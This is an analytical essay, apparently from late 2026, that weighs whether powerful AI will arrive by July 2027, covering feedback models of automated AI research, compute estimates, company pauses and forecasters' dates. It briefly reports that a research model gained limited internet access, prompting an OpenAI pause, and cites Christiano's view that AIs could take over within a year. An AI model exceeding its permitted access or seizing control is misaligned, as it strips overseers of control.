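The result falls well short of the CRISPR-like discovery Amodei was not certain AI could make. CRISPR became important because scientists spent years in the laboratory working out what it did and then how to use it. As of early October, nobody knew what Claude's enzyme system does.

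Medicine is even slower. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a promising trial of a lung drug that specialised AI tools had helped to discover. But the trial had only 71 patients, lasted 12 weeks, and came years after the drug's discovery. Even an AI that designed drugs better than any Nobel laureate would have to wait for trials.

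Exams are a quicker test, but they don't measure the ability to do research. On GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, people who had or were studying for doctorates in the relevant field scored 65%. OpenAI's o1 model beat experts on the hardest part of the test in September 2024, but it was far from able to run a research project.

### Novels

Anthropic's definition also includes the ability to write extremely good novels. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked trained writers and AI models to imitate award-winning authors, then had readers compare the results without knowing which was which. Expert readers strongly preferred the human writing when the models had only been given instructions and examples. After they trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete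 works, the expert readers preferred the AI's writing.

The study is good evidence that AI can write an excellent page, but weak evidence about novels. The excerpts were at most 450 words long, and a 90,000-word novel is 200 times longer. A novelist also has to invent characters and a plot and keep them interesting for hundreds of pages, while the models were imitating someone else's voice. The models are more than a year old, so today's may do better.

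### Is mathematics enough?

The best argument that AI nearly matches leading researchers comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety. He thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). That covers a lot of programming, cryptography and theoretical physics, and any engineering that a reliable simulation can check. People who wrongly thought that the hardest problems in mathematics needed a kind of creativity that AI lacked should also be less sure that biology is different.

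Williams raises the opposite possibility, that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A mathematician can start with only the problem, but a biologist needs data that may not exist yet, and has to judge which experiment is worth paying for and whether a surprising result is a discovery or contamination. OpenAI's and Epoch's results on real work suggest that AI is still weak at this sort of judgement.

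Checking a proof can also be much faster than running an experiment. One program checked the full Riemann proof in under half an hour, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The 207 days between 6 December and 1 July leave time for almost 10,000 checks of that length in a row, or 14 two-week experiments. Laboratories can run many experiments at once, but an AI that needs the result of one experiment to choose the next can't learn much faster than if it ran them one at a time.

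The forecast is still possible. The definition requires an AI to be more skilled than a laureate but doesn't require it to have finished any discoveries, and laureates have to wait for experiments too. An AI could therefore reach that level in biology by July without anyone being able to prove it. But of the five fields the definition names, AI has clearly reached the required level only in mathematics, though there is a good case that it has also done so in parts of programming. To meet the standard in "most relevant fields", it would also have to reach that level in at least one of biology, engineering or writing.

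## How soon could powerful AI follow once AI research is automated?

Powerful AI could follow within a few months of automated AI research, or it could take several years. It could arrive by early 2027 only if the gap is near the short end of that range.

If AI kept improving at its late-2026 pace, it would not usually finish engineering jobs that take people many months until about the middle of 2028. For powerful AI to arrive by 1 July 2027, AI therefore has to take over most of the work of improving AI and do it much faster than people can. Then it has to become as good at most other fields as it is at AI research. On 6 December, 207 days were left for both steps. Greenblatt's milestone timeline allows about one month for the second step. In the Redwood Research post, he thought powerful AI would probably not arrive by early 2027 even if AI fully automated engineering by the end of 2026.

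### A simple model of the feedback loop

Tom Davidson, who studies this question at the research group Forethought, describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI (Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*).

The second stage is uncertain because research also needs chips to run experiments on. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation of Greenblatt's that includes both:

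pace of software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

"Software" here means everything that makes AI better without more chips, such as algorithms and training methods. Doubling both inputs doubles the pace of software progress, while doubling only labour multiplies it by 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

Two more assumptions turn this into a loop. First, once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient provides twice as much research labour, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Second, easy discoveries come first, so after each doubling of efficiency the next one takes d times as much effort. If the number of chips stays fixed, then:

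pace after a doubling = pace before it × 1.46 / d

Progress speeds up if d is below 1.46 and slows down if it is above.

The model also needs a starting speed. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has improved about sixfold a year, or doubled every 4.6 months. Davidson expects automated AI R&D to make overall AI progress 2 to 3 times faster even if it doesn't keep accelerating. If software accounts for half of progress, it would have to improve 3 to 5 times faster to produce that speedup. We can therefore suppose that the first doubling after automation takes one month.

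Nobody knows how many doublings separate automated AI research from powerful AI. The table covers four doublings, which would take about a year and a half at the old rate, and ten, which would take almost four years.

| Extra effort for each new doubling (d) | Pace of progress | Time for 4 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | Speeds up | 3 months | 5 months |
| 1.46 times | Stays the same | 4 months | 10 months |
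| 2 times | Slows down | 7 months | 5 years |

Past progress gives a rough estimate of d. Before AI helped much, software improved fairly steadily while companies kept adding researchers and chips, so the extra effort must have roughly offset the rising difficulty. If labour doubled each year and research compute quadrupled, effort grew 2.7-fold a year. Software doubled 2.6 times a year, which makes d about 1.47, almost exactly the dividing line. If labour grew only 1.3-fold a year, d is 1.35, and if it tripled, d is 1.6. Over that range, four doublings take about 3.5 to 4.5 months, and ten take 7 to 15 months.

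These growth rates are guesses, but they show how little time the forecast allows. Even with a gap of four doublings, AI would have to fully automate AI research by a date between mid-February and mid-March 2027. If the first doubling took two months instead of one, every time in the table would double, and automation would have to happen by the end of December 2026 at the latest. The five-year figure, however, is too long because companies would buy many more chips over that period.

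The main disagreement is over how much compute matters. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared software progress with growth in the number of human researchers and concluded that the loop would probably accelerate. Leaving compute out of the model above raises the dividing line from 1.46 to 2, which makes acceleration much easier. Eth and Davidson treat limited compute as a separate obstacle and think researchers could plausibly overcome it, partly because better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs.

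### The case for a short gap

*AI 2027* puts about six months between a superhuman coder and powerful AI. It argues that AI can first get very good at AI research, then use that skill to find faster ways of learning everything else. AI therefore doesn't need to learn biology or law while people are still doing most of the AI research.

The recent evidence from Anthropic gives this some support. Davidson says a moderate rise in the ECI came with a large rise in useful research labour, so the first stage of the loop is much stronger than he had thought. He also thinks the doubled pace rules out the view that a compute shortage would make extra labour nearly useless. But he thinks a shortage could still matter later, and he considers an ever-accelerating loop far from inevitable.

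Tadepalli's argument weakens even the part about compute. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips for experiments. Allowing for that reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. METR did rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a company can expand its experiments without making its training runs grow faster. Tadepalli's argument rests on incentives, so it doesn't show how much research compute actually grew. But if the recent speed-up depended on extra chips, labour alone might not keep it going after automation, because a company can't multiply its chips several times over in a few months.

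METR found no obvious bottleneck, as Lorica emphasises, and this also favours a short gap, although the analysis behind the finding is redacted. But the absence of a bottleneck isn't enough for powerful AI to arrive by early 2027. Progress could speed up from two to three times the old pace over the next year without hitting one, and powerful AI would still be late.

Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a hypothetical AI company with the same total compute as today's but far fewer researchers and much less time. If you think this company would find far fewer new algorithms than today's companies, you should also expect a company with a huge number of fast AI researchers to find far more. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only compute matters. But the two cases aren't perfectly symmetrical, because a company that added many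 researchers without adding compute would probably soon run short of compute for their experiments.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects automated research to compress so much progress into one year that AI soon matches the best experts in every field, though he uses "soon" loosely, to include dates as late as 2030. Earlier this year he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away.

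### The case for a long gap

Greenblatt expects "last mile" problems. AI may learn almost everything an engineer does but still lack a few skills that are rarely needed and hard to train. People would have to stay involved, and research would move only as fast as they could work. He adds that trends in the length of tasks AI can complete may already reflect some of these problems, and that partial automation should help researchers fix the remaining weaknesses faster.

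Inventing new methods may be one of those skills. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI asked agents to find a machine learning improvement as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had never seen. That paper's technique lets a model teach itself from its past mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of its gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. The test covered only one technique, and its budget was small by an AI company's standards. Agents did far better on Anthropic's AI safety problem, but people had set up that problem for them, while Owen and Bye were testing whether AI can carry out a whole research project.

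METR's horizons compare AI with fairly good engineers, but fully automating engineering requires beating the best people at the hardest jobs. Greenblatt says AI often takes more than a year to go from matching decent professionals to beating the best ones. AI improved faster than that in mathematics in 2026, but a computer can check proofs, so mathematics may be a poor guide to fields without such quick feedback.

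The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected a limited supply of chips for experiments to constrain progress even with abundant AI labour. They also thought AI could learn more from the same chips by designing better experiments, running them at smaller scale, or working on improvements that don't need large experiments. Their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times. If powerful AI is two years of ordinary progress away, it would take a year to arrive at a speed-up of 2 and about five weeks at 20.

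It is also possible that some algorithms help only in very large models, in which case researchers would need large training runs rather than small experiments to find them. Davidson raises this possibility but thinks METR's failure to find bottlenecks counts against it.

Eth and Davidson point out that each new generation of AI could also take months to train, and that a faster loop would need shorter runs. If a company automated AI research on 1 March and a full training run took three months, it would have time for only one such run before July, so the new model would have to be powerful AI almost on the first try. The company could still improve existing models through reinforcement learning or better harnesses, which takes less time.

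AI then has to master fields other than AI research. An AI company can record every experiment it runs and train its models on the results, so AI research supplies much of its own training data. Biology laboratories and engineering firms have far less data that an AI company can use, and some of what a model would need to know comes only from new experiments. Today's models also gain most of their lasting skills when a company trains a new version, so they can't learn a profession on the job as a new employee does.

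Greenblatt doubts that gathering data from the physical world matters much, and in his milestone timeline models soon need less of it. A company could also put thousands of copies to work in different jobs and train the next model on what they all learned. This could work very well over a few years, but doing it in four months seems less plausible, especially in sciences where one experiment can last weeks.

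Given these obstacles, Greenblatt guessed that one to four years might pass between automated engineering and powerful AI. He put a question mark after the figure and had some sympathy for arguments that the gap would be short. He made the guess in November 2025, before AI beat several of his forecasts, so it may be too long. But even a one-year gap would miss the deadline, by five months if AI had automated engineering on 6 December 2026.

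### Could a company run millions of fast copies?

Amodei's definition of powerful AI requires millions of copies of the model running at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed on the computers that trained it. Published figures allow a rough check of whether those computers could do this.

In 2025 DeepSeek reported that a server with eight of Nvidia's H800 chips produced about 14,800 tokens a second while running its V3 and R1 models, or about 1,850 per chip. If powerful AI needs ten times as much computing per token, each chip would produce about 185 tokens a second. People speak at about 3 tokens a second, so a copy working at 10 times that speed would need 30, and one chip could run about six copies.

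A company can train a model with far fewer chips than it has in total. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. About 30,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days if each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Anthropic's October 2025 deal with Google alone covered up to a million of Google's TPU chips.

| Chips | Copies at 10 times human speed | Copies at 100 times human speed |
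|---|---|---|
| 30,000 (one training run) | About 200,000 | About 20,000 |
| 1 million (a large company's supply) | About 6 million | About 600,000 |

Read literally, the definition requires at least five times as many chips as current training runs use. A company that used all its chips could run millions of copies at the lower speed but not at the higher one. The last column is also optimistic, because a chip that answers each user very quickly serves fewer users at once. DeepSeek's service averaged 20 to 22 tokens a second per user, about seven times the speed of speech.

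Tokens are a crude measure of speed, since an AI may write several pages of reasoning about something an expert sees immediately. On the other hand, four doublings of software efficiency, a 16-fold gain, would let the 30,000 chips run about 3 million copies if the whole gain went into running more copies. A company would probably use some of it to make the model smarter.

So a shortage of copies is unlikely to make the forecast fail. But the copies need the same chips as experiments. In the model above, a company that moved half its research compute from experiments to running AI researchers would need 76% more research labour to keep its old pace.

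### Pauses and agreed limits

The forecast could also fail if companies choose to slow down. OpenAI did so twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that training has since resumed without live internet access.

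After Amodei called in September for companies to slow down, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a frontier-advancing model to improve later ones. In June, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic had said it would slow or pause only if rival companies near the frontier verifiably did the same.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). The limits would change over time. Because powerful AI is by definition better than the best people in most fields, an early limit could easily stop companies just short of building it.

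| Cause | Possible delay to powerful AI before July 2027 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Up to 2 weeks, at OpenAI only |
| OpenAI's September pause | Up to 11 days, at OpenAI only |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | 6 weeks, or more if security and alignment work takes longer |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 2 weeks for each new generation, so perhaps 2 to 6 weeks |
| Agreed limits | None without an agreement, up to nearly 7 months with one |

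The two OpenAI pauses are already over, so November's measurements of AI progress include any delay they caused. Subtracting the pauses from projections based on those measurements would count them twice. Anthropic's 14-day wait slows progress little now but would slow it more as the loop got faster. If AI produced a useful new generation every month, waiting two weeks each time would make every cycle 50% longer.

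These delays don't simply add up, because any company's system would fulfil the forecast. If the leading company pauses, powerful AI is delayed only until a rival catches up. In October, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were about two months ahead of Google's on the ECI. If both companies paused and Google did not, powerful AI would be delayed by about two months at most, assuming the gap between unreleased models is similar. Only an agreement covering all the leading companies could delay it for much longer.

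Such an agreement by July seems possible but not likely, because the companies don't yet agree on what to measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity. Kaplan replied that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, so they might reach powerful AI without exceeding the limit. Governments could impose a limit instead, though in June Amodei focused on blocking the release of unsafe models. Blocking a release would not make the forecast fail, since the model would already exist.

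Anthropic's forecast has no exception for pauses, so it fails if powerful AI doesn't exist by 1 July 2027, whatever the reason. Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, state that their forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a pause that everyone observed until after July would leave those forecasts untested.

Whether Anthropic misunderstood the technology is a separate question. A fair way to answer it is to extend the deadline only by the time that pauses delayed the leading companies as a group. If every leading company stopped for three months, powerful AI in September 2027 would suggest that Anthropic had judged the technology about right. A long pause would make this harder to judge, because nobody would know how quickly AI would have improved without it. The best evidence would then be what the strongest models, including unreleased ones, could do on the day the pause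 began.

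## What dates do forecasters give?

Most forecasters outside Anthropic think powerful AI probably won't exist by 1 July 2027. But several moved their dates much earlier in November 2026, and the earliest dates now imply a roughly 10–20% chance of powerful AI by 1 July 2027.

Hardly anyone forecasts powerful AI itself, so its probability has to be inferred from forecasts of related milestones. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, asks about two other kinds of general AI. The AI Futures Project forecasts several stages of automated research and what follows them. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts "Minimal AGI".

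| Event | What has to exist | Compared with powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | One system that passes a simple Turing test, a common-sense language test, a school maths exam and a test on an old video game | Much easier |
| General AI (Metaculus) | One system that passes a harder Turing test, answers exam questions in many subjects, solves programming problems and assembles a model car | Easier, except that it needs a robot |
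| Minimal AGI (Legg) | AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do | Easier |
| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | AI that a leading company would keep for coding even if that meant losing its human software engineers | Easier |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (AI Futures Project) | AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI | Easier, because it covers only AI research |
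| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (AI Futures Project) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks | Slightly harder, because powerful AI has to lead only in most fields |

In a Turing test, judges chat with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. Metaculus's harder version lasts two hours. The judges can send images and audio, and they are told to ask difficult questions. A developer's credible statement that its system meets all the criteria is enough to settle the forecasting question.

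The robot requirement is odd because powerful AI doesn't need a body. It could arrive well before a machine that can build a model car from the instructions.

### Metaculus

The table combines the latest figures with older ones from two Metaculus questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

| | About the end of 2024 | Early 2025 | Between July and October 2026 |
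|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI, median | December 2026 | – | September 2027 |
| General AI, median | January 2032 | April 2030 | November 2030 |
| General AI, middle half of the probability | July 2027 to April 2043 | October 2026 to April 2038 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

Around the start of 2025, Metaculus users moved their median date for general AI almost two years earlier. They have since moved it seven months later, despite AI's progress in 2026. The date by which they give general AI a 25% chance has moved more, from October 2026 in early 2025 to March 2028 in the second half of 2026. Each date was a little under two years away at the time of the forecast. Amodei's forecast of "a year or two" has moved later in much the same way.

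These forecasts put less than a 25% chance on general AI by July 2027. If the 25% is spread evenly from September 2026 to March 2028, about 13 percentage points fall before 1 July 2027. The chance of powerful AI could be higher than that if users mostly expect the robotics requirement to take longest, or lower if they think current models are already close to meeting the other requirements. The latest figures predate METR's November report on Anthropic, so they may have changed.

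For weakly general AI, the same method gives a probability of about 45% by 1 July 2027. This forecast is a poor guide to when powerful AI will arrive, because today's models can probably do most of what the criteria require. The date may depend mainly on when somebody runs the tests and Metaculus accepts the result.

Metaculus's forecasts are also somewhat inconsistent with each other. Users expect superintelligence a median of 28 months after weakly general AI, which implies a date of about January 2030, ten months before their median for ordinary general AI. Only 357 people answered the question about the gap, compared with about 1,900 for general AI, and adding medians gives only an approximate date. Still, the mismatch suggests that many users have a looser definition of general AI in mind than the one in the question's criteria.

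A play-money prediction market that copies the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, has had an expected date of early 2036. That date is an average on a scale that runs to 2100, so a small chance of a very late date makes it much later. A median from the same traders would probably be earlier.

### How the AI Futures Project's model works

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are more useful for testing Anthropic's date because they describe a route to something like powerful AI. Their model tracks "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given ability, effective compute doubles. The model estimates how fast effective compute will grow and how much would be needed to train an Automated Coder. The growth estimate includes the help AI gives researchers.

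Nobody knows that second number. At first the group estimated it from METR's time horizons, but it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate it. One used revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The other, which the group preferred, used coding uplift, or how much AI helps software engineers.

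The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate:

months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put the uplift at 2 in August, the uplift needed at 20, and the doubling time at 5 months. Subtracting 1 from each uplift leaves 1 and 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

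The forecast date depends heavily on how fast coding uplift doubles. Anthropic's staff had reported an increase from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling time of about 2 months, which puts the Automated Coder around the start of May 2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* corrects the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend. That moves the date to November 2027. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

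The date also depends on the starting uplift. METR's later figures for Anthropic suggest that researchers there may be about 5 times faster. If uplift starts at 5 in November and doubles every 5 months, the project's first milestone arrives in October 2027. Starting at 12, the figure from Anthropic's informal staff polls, moves it to March 2027. So even the first milestone arrives before July only with the most generous inputs.

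The full model adds several effects that the formula leaves out. The doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more coding tasks, which brings the date forward. Since August, it has also accounted for the time a company needs to train a new system before benefiting from better algorithms, which makes very fast progress after automation less likely.

### Three updates in 2026

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
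|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave METR's time horizons as the main reason for April's change. They shortened their estimate of the horizons' doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one, based on how impressed he was by Opus 4.6. At a doubling time of 4 months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

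Lifland's forecast changed little in August. At that point, he gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2070. He therefore gave AI only about a one in ten chance of passing even this easier milestone within Anthropic's window.

In November, all of the project's forecasters said that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, with medians between May and November. For Lifland this meant bringing a harder milestone forward to more than two years before his August date for an easier one. Lifland and colleagues attribute the change mainly to METR's report, and used several methods to turn it into dates:

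| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's graph of how much research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing uplift from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

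Only the last method gives a date early enough for powerful AI to arrive by July. In the *AI 2027* scenario, powerful AI comes about a month after the Superhuman AI Researcher. Adding that gap to the last method's date would give March 2027, which is also the date in Greenblatt's milestone timeline.

That row deserves less weight than the others. Even the most aggressive version of the model gave a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance, so keeping only the matching runs selects the most extreme few per cent. It also treats METR's estimate as exact, though METR thought the true overall acceleration could be as low as 1.3. When a rough measurement is this far from a model's prediction, the true value is often somewhere between the two. The model may also be wrong, in which case its fastest runs aren't a good guide either. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a speed-up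 of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later.

The forecasters put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. They give no figure for July 2027, but this range allows a rough estimate. Most of the chance must fall late in the year, because AI has to automate research first. If the monthly chance starts at zero on 10 November 2026 and rises steadily until the end of 2027, a bit under a third of the total falls before 1 July 2027, which gives 11–20%. Powerful AI is slightly easier to achieve, so its chance would be a little higher. But their forecasts, unlike Anthropic's, assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

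### How accurate has *AI 2027* been?

The project also checks its scenario against events. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its latest monthly revenue times twelve) had reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, but the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. AI's help to researchers was furthest behind, mostly because the forecasters decided they had overestimated it at the start.

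By August, overall progress was 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, which began in April 2025 and reaches something like powerful AI in September 2027. A steady 75% of the scenario's pace would delay that to about July 2028, and 90% would delay it to the end of 2027. To meet Anthropic's deadline, progress since April 2025 would have to average nearly 10% faster than in the scenario.

November's evidence is much more favourable. According to Lifland and colleagues, if METR is right, AI is already speeding up progress by an amount that the scenario doesn't reach for another five months. Powerful AI would arrive around April 2027, inside the window, if everything else were also five months ahead, but little else is. On METR's tasks, GPT-6 Astra is still below even the milestone timeline's level for June 2026. Faster research shortens the time a company needs to make the remaining progress, but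 doesn't eliminate it.

### Greenblatt, Cotra and Todd

Greenblatt is the only one of these forecasters who gave a probability for Anthropic's own claim. In November 2025 he put it at 6%, rising to 15% if AI met his milestones through June 2026. In that case he would also have given a 25% chance by mid-2028, so he would still have expected powerful AI to arrive more than a year late.

AI came close to the June milestone for speeding up engineers but missed the one for task length, so his rule doesn't determine what his forecast should be now. METR's report found a much bigger speed-up than he had expected this year, which is a reason to go above 6%. But thirteen of the twenty months between his forecast and the deadline have passed without powerful AI, and AI has not yet automated engineering. A figure of around 5–15% would be consistent with what he has written, though he might not accept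 it.

His business forecasts have also been too low. In the Redwood Research post, he expected AI companies to have annualised revenue of around $100 billion by May 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue reached that level by July 2026.

Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to correct an error without overcorrecting. In January she forecast a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026. That soon looked far too low, and in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* she guessed over 100 hours instead. GPT-6 Astra's horizon in November was about 40 hours, so far closer to her first forecast. This doesn't prove the second wrong, because a month remains and the tasks were different.

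In the same post, she stood by a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. She had considered lowering it after other forecasters told her it was too high, but kept it because big projects are easier to divide than small ones. A team can divide six months of programming into jobs of a week or two, but five people can't usefully split an hour of debugging. If AI can divide work the same way, agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks could take on projects of almost any size. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because dividing up a large project well might itself take months.

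After METR's report, Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation pointed to superintelligence within a year, though she had not seen the unredacted report. A year from 6 November 2026 is four months after Anthropic's deadline, but powerful AI would come somewhat before superintelligence.

Todd thinks Claude may be close to automating Anthropic's research by the end of 2027. If that is right, powerful AI would arrive at least several months after the early 2027 deadline, unless AI became superb at other subjects before it had fully automated research.

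Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, has one of the most alarming views. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano thinks that AI is on pace for very rapid progress and that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, a range that starts in May 2027. But he is warning about a possibility, and AI might take over without being better than Nobel laureates in most fields.

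### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

On 25 November, Legg put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). If the 65% is spread evenly over the months until 2028, about 35% falls before 1 July 2027. The chance of powerful AI by then must be well below that, because an AI that can do what people typically can is much less capable than one that beats Nobel laureates, even if it is already superhuman in mathematics.

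Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, expects AGI within two to three years, or between October 2028 and October 2029, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He sets a higher standard for AGI than Legg does, requiring the full range of human mental abilities. He has suggested testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity.

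OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 also falls after Anthropic's date. So the leaders of Anthropic's two main rivals, who can see their own unreleased models, mostly give dates outside the window. Their dates are better evidence than most outsiders' opinions, though they would be weaker evidence if Anthropic's unreleased models were far ahead of its rivals'.

### Reasons to expect later dates

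Mowshowitz moved his dates only a little earlier after METR's report. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a serious possibility, but that some people wrongly treat it as the expected outcome.

Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he points out that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, while people who forecast late dates mostly doubt the next step, from automating AI research to automating everything else. METR's report gives them no reason to drop that doubt.

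He also thinks the uplift figures are far too high. He calculates that if AI made each of Anthropic's researchers 7 times faster, the company should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its AI. The percentage is so high because extra people help less than extra speed. His numbers fit an assumption that doubling the pace takes four times as many people. Working 7 times faster would then be worth 49 times the staff, so one forty-ninth of the researchers, about 2%, could do as much with AI as all of them could without it.

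In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would give up only 40% of their team's headcount. On the same assumption, this implies AI makes each person only 1.3 times faster, and overall AI progress 1.10 to 1.12 times faster. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be only slightly higher.

This is a good way to ask the question, because people find it easier to exaggerate a multiple than to imagine losing their colleagues. But OpenAI's researchers compared frontier AI with the older GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so the 1.3 leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. Even if that was a further factor of 1.5, the total would be about 2, far below the 12 that Anthropic's staff report.

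Tadepalli also cites Google, whose latest Gemini models have caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's on many benchmarks, although its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. If AI-assisted research already determined which company leads, Google should have fallen further behind. Google may still be behind on unreleased models, as he acknowledges, and it has plenty of chips to make up for slower research.

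### How far to trust these forecasts

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts, including some from superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions), with what happened over the next 18 months.

| What they forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
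| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: median about 2054 | September 2026 |

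Superforecasters and the public made the largest errors, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly predicted faster progress than occurred. Todd found that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen.

Anthropic made its forecast in March 2025, about 22 months before January 2027. Applying Todd's rule, which multiplies that interval by one to three, gives a range from January 2027 to September 2030. Only the first few months of that range meet the deadline. The rule is weak evidence here because it comes from much shorter forecasts, but it gives some reason not to assume that Anthropic is wrong by decades.

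The errors in the table also don't mean that every forecast should move earlier. Four of the five concern mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic growth. Powerful AI also needs progress on tasks where a computer can't check the answer, and there is little sign that forecasters have underestimated progress on those as badly.

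The forecasts draw on much of the same evidence, so their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Kokotajlo was struck that his three methods gave nearly the same date in August, but he had chosen the inputs for all of them. METR's time horizons drove the April update, and its report on Anthropic drove the November one. Davidson also moved his dates because of that report, and Cotra works at METR.

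Incentives could bias the forecasts too. AI companies raise money more easily if investors expect powerful AI soon. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause or slow down, and early dates make its case more urgent. Tadepalli finds it suspicious that people react so much more strongly to evidence for early dates than to evidence against them. Kokotajlo's record partly answers this concern, because he moves his dates later when progress is slower than he expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported that his median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario, and by August 2025 it was the end of 2029.

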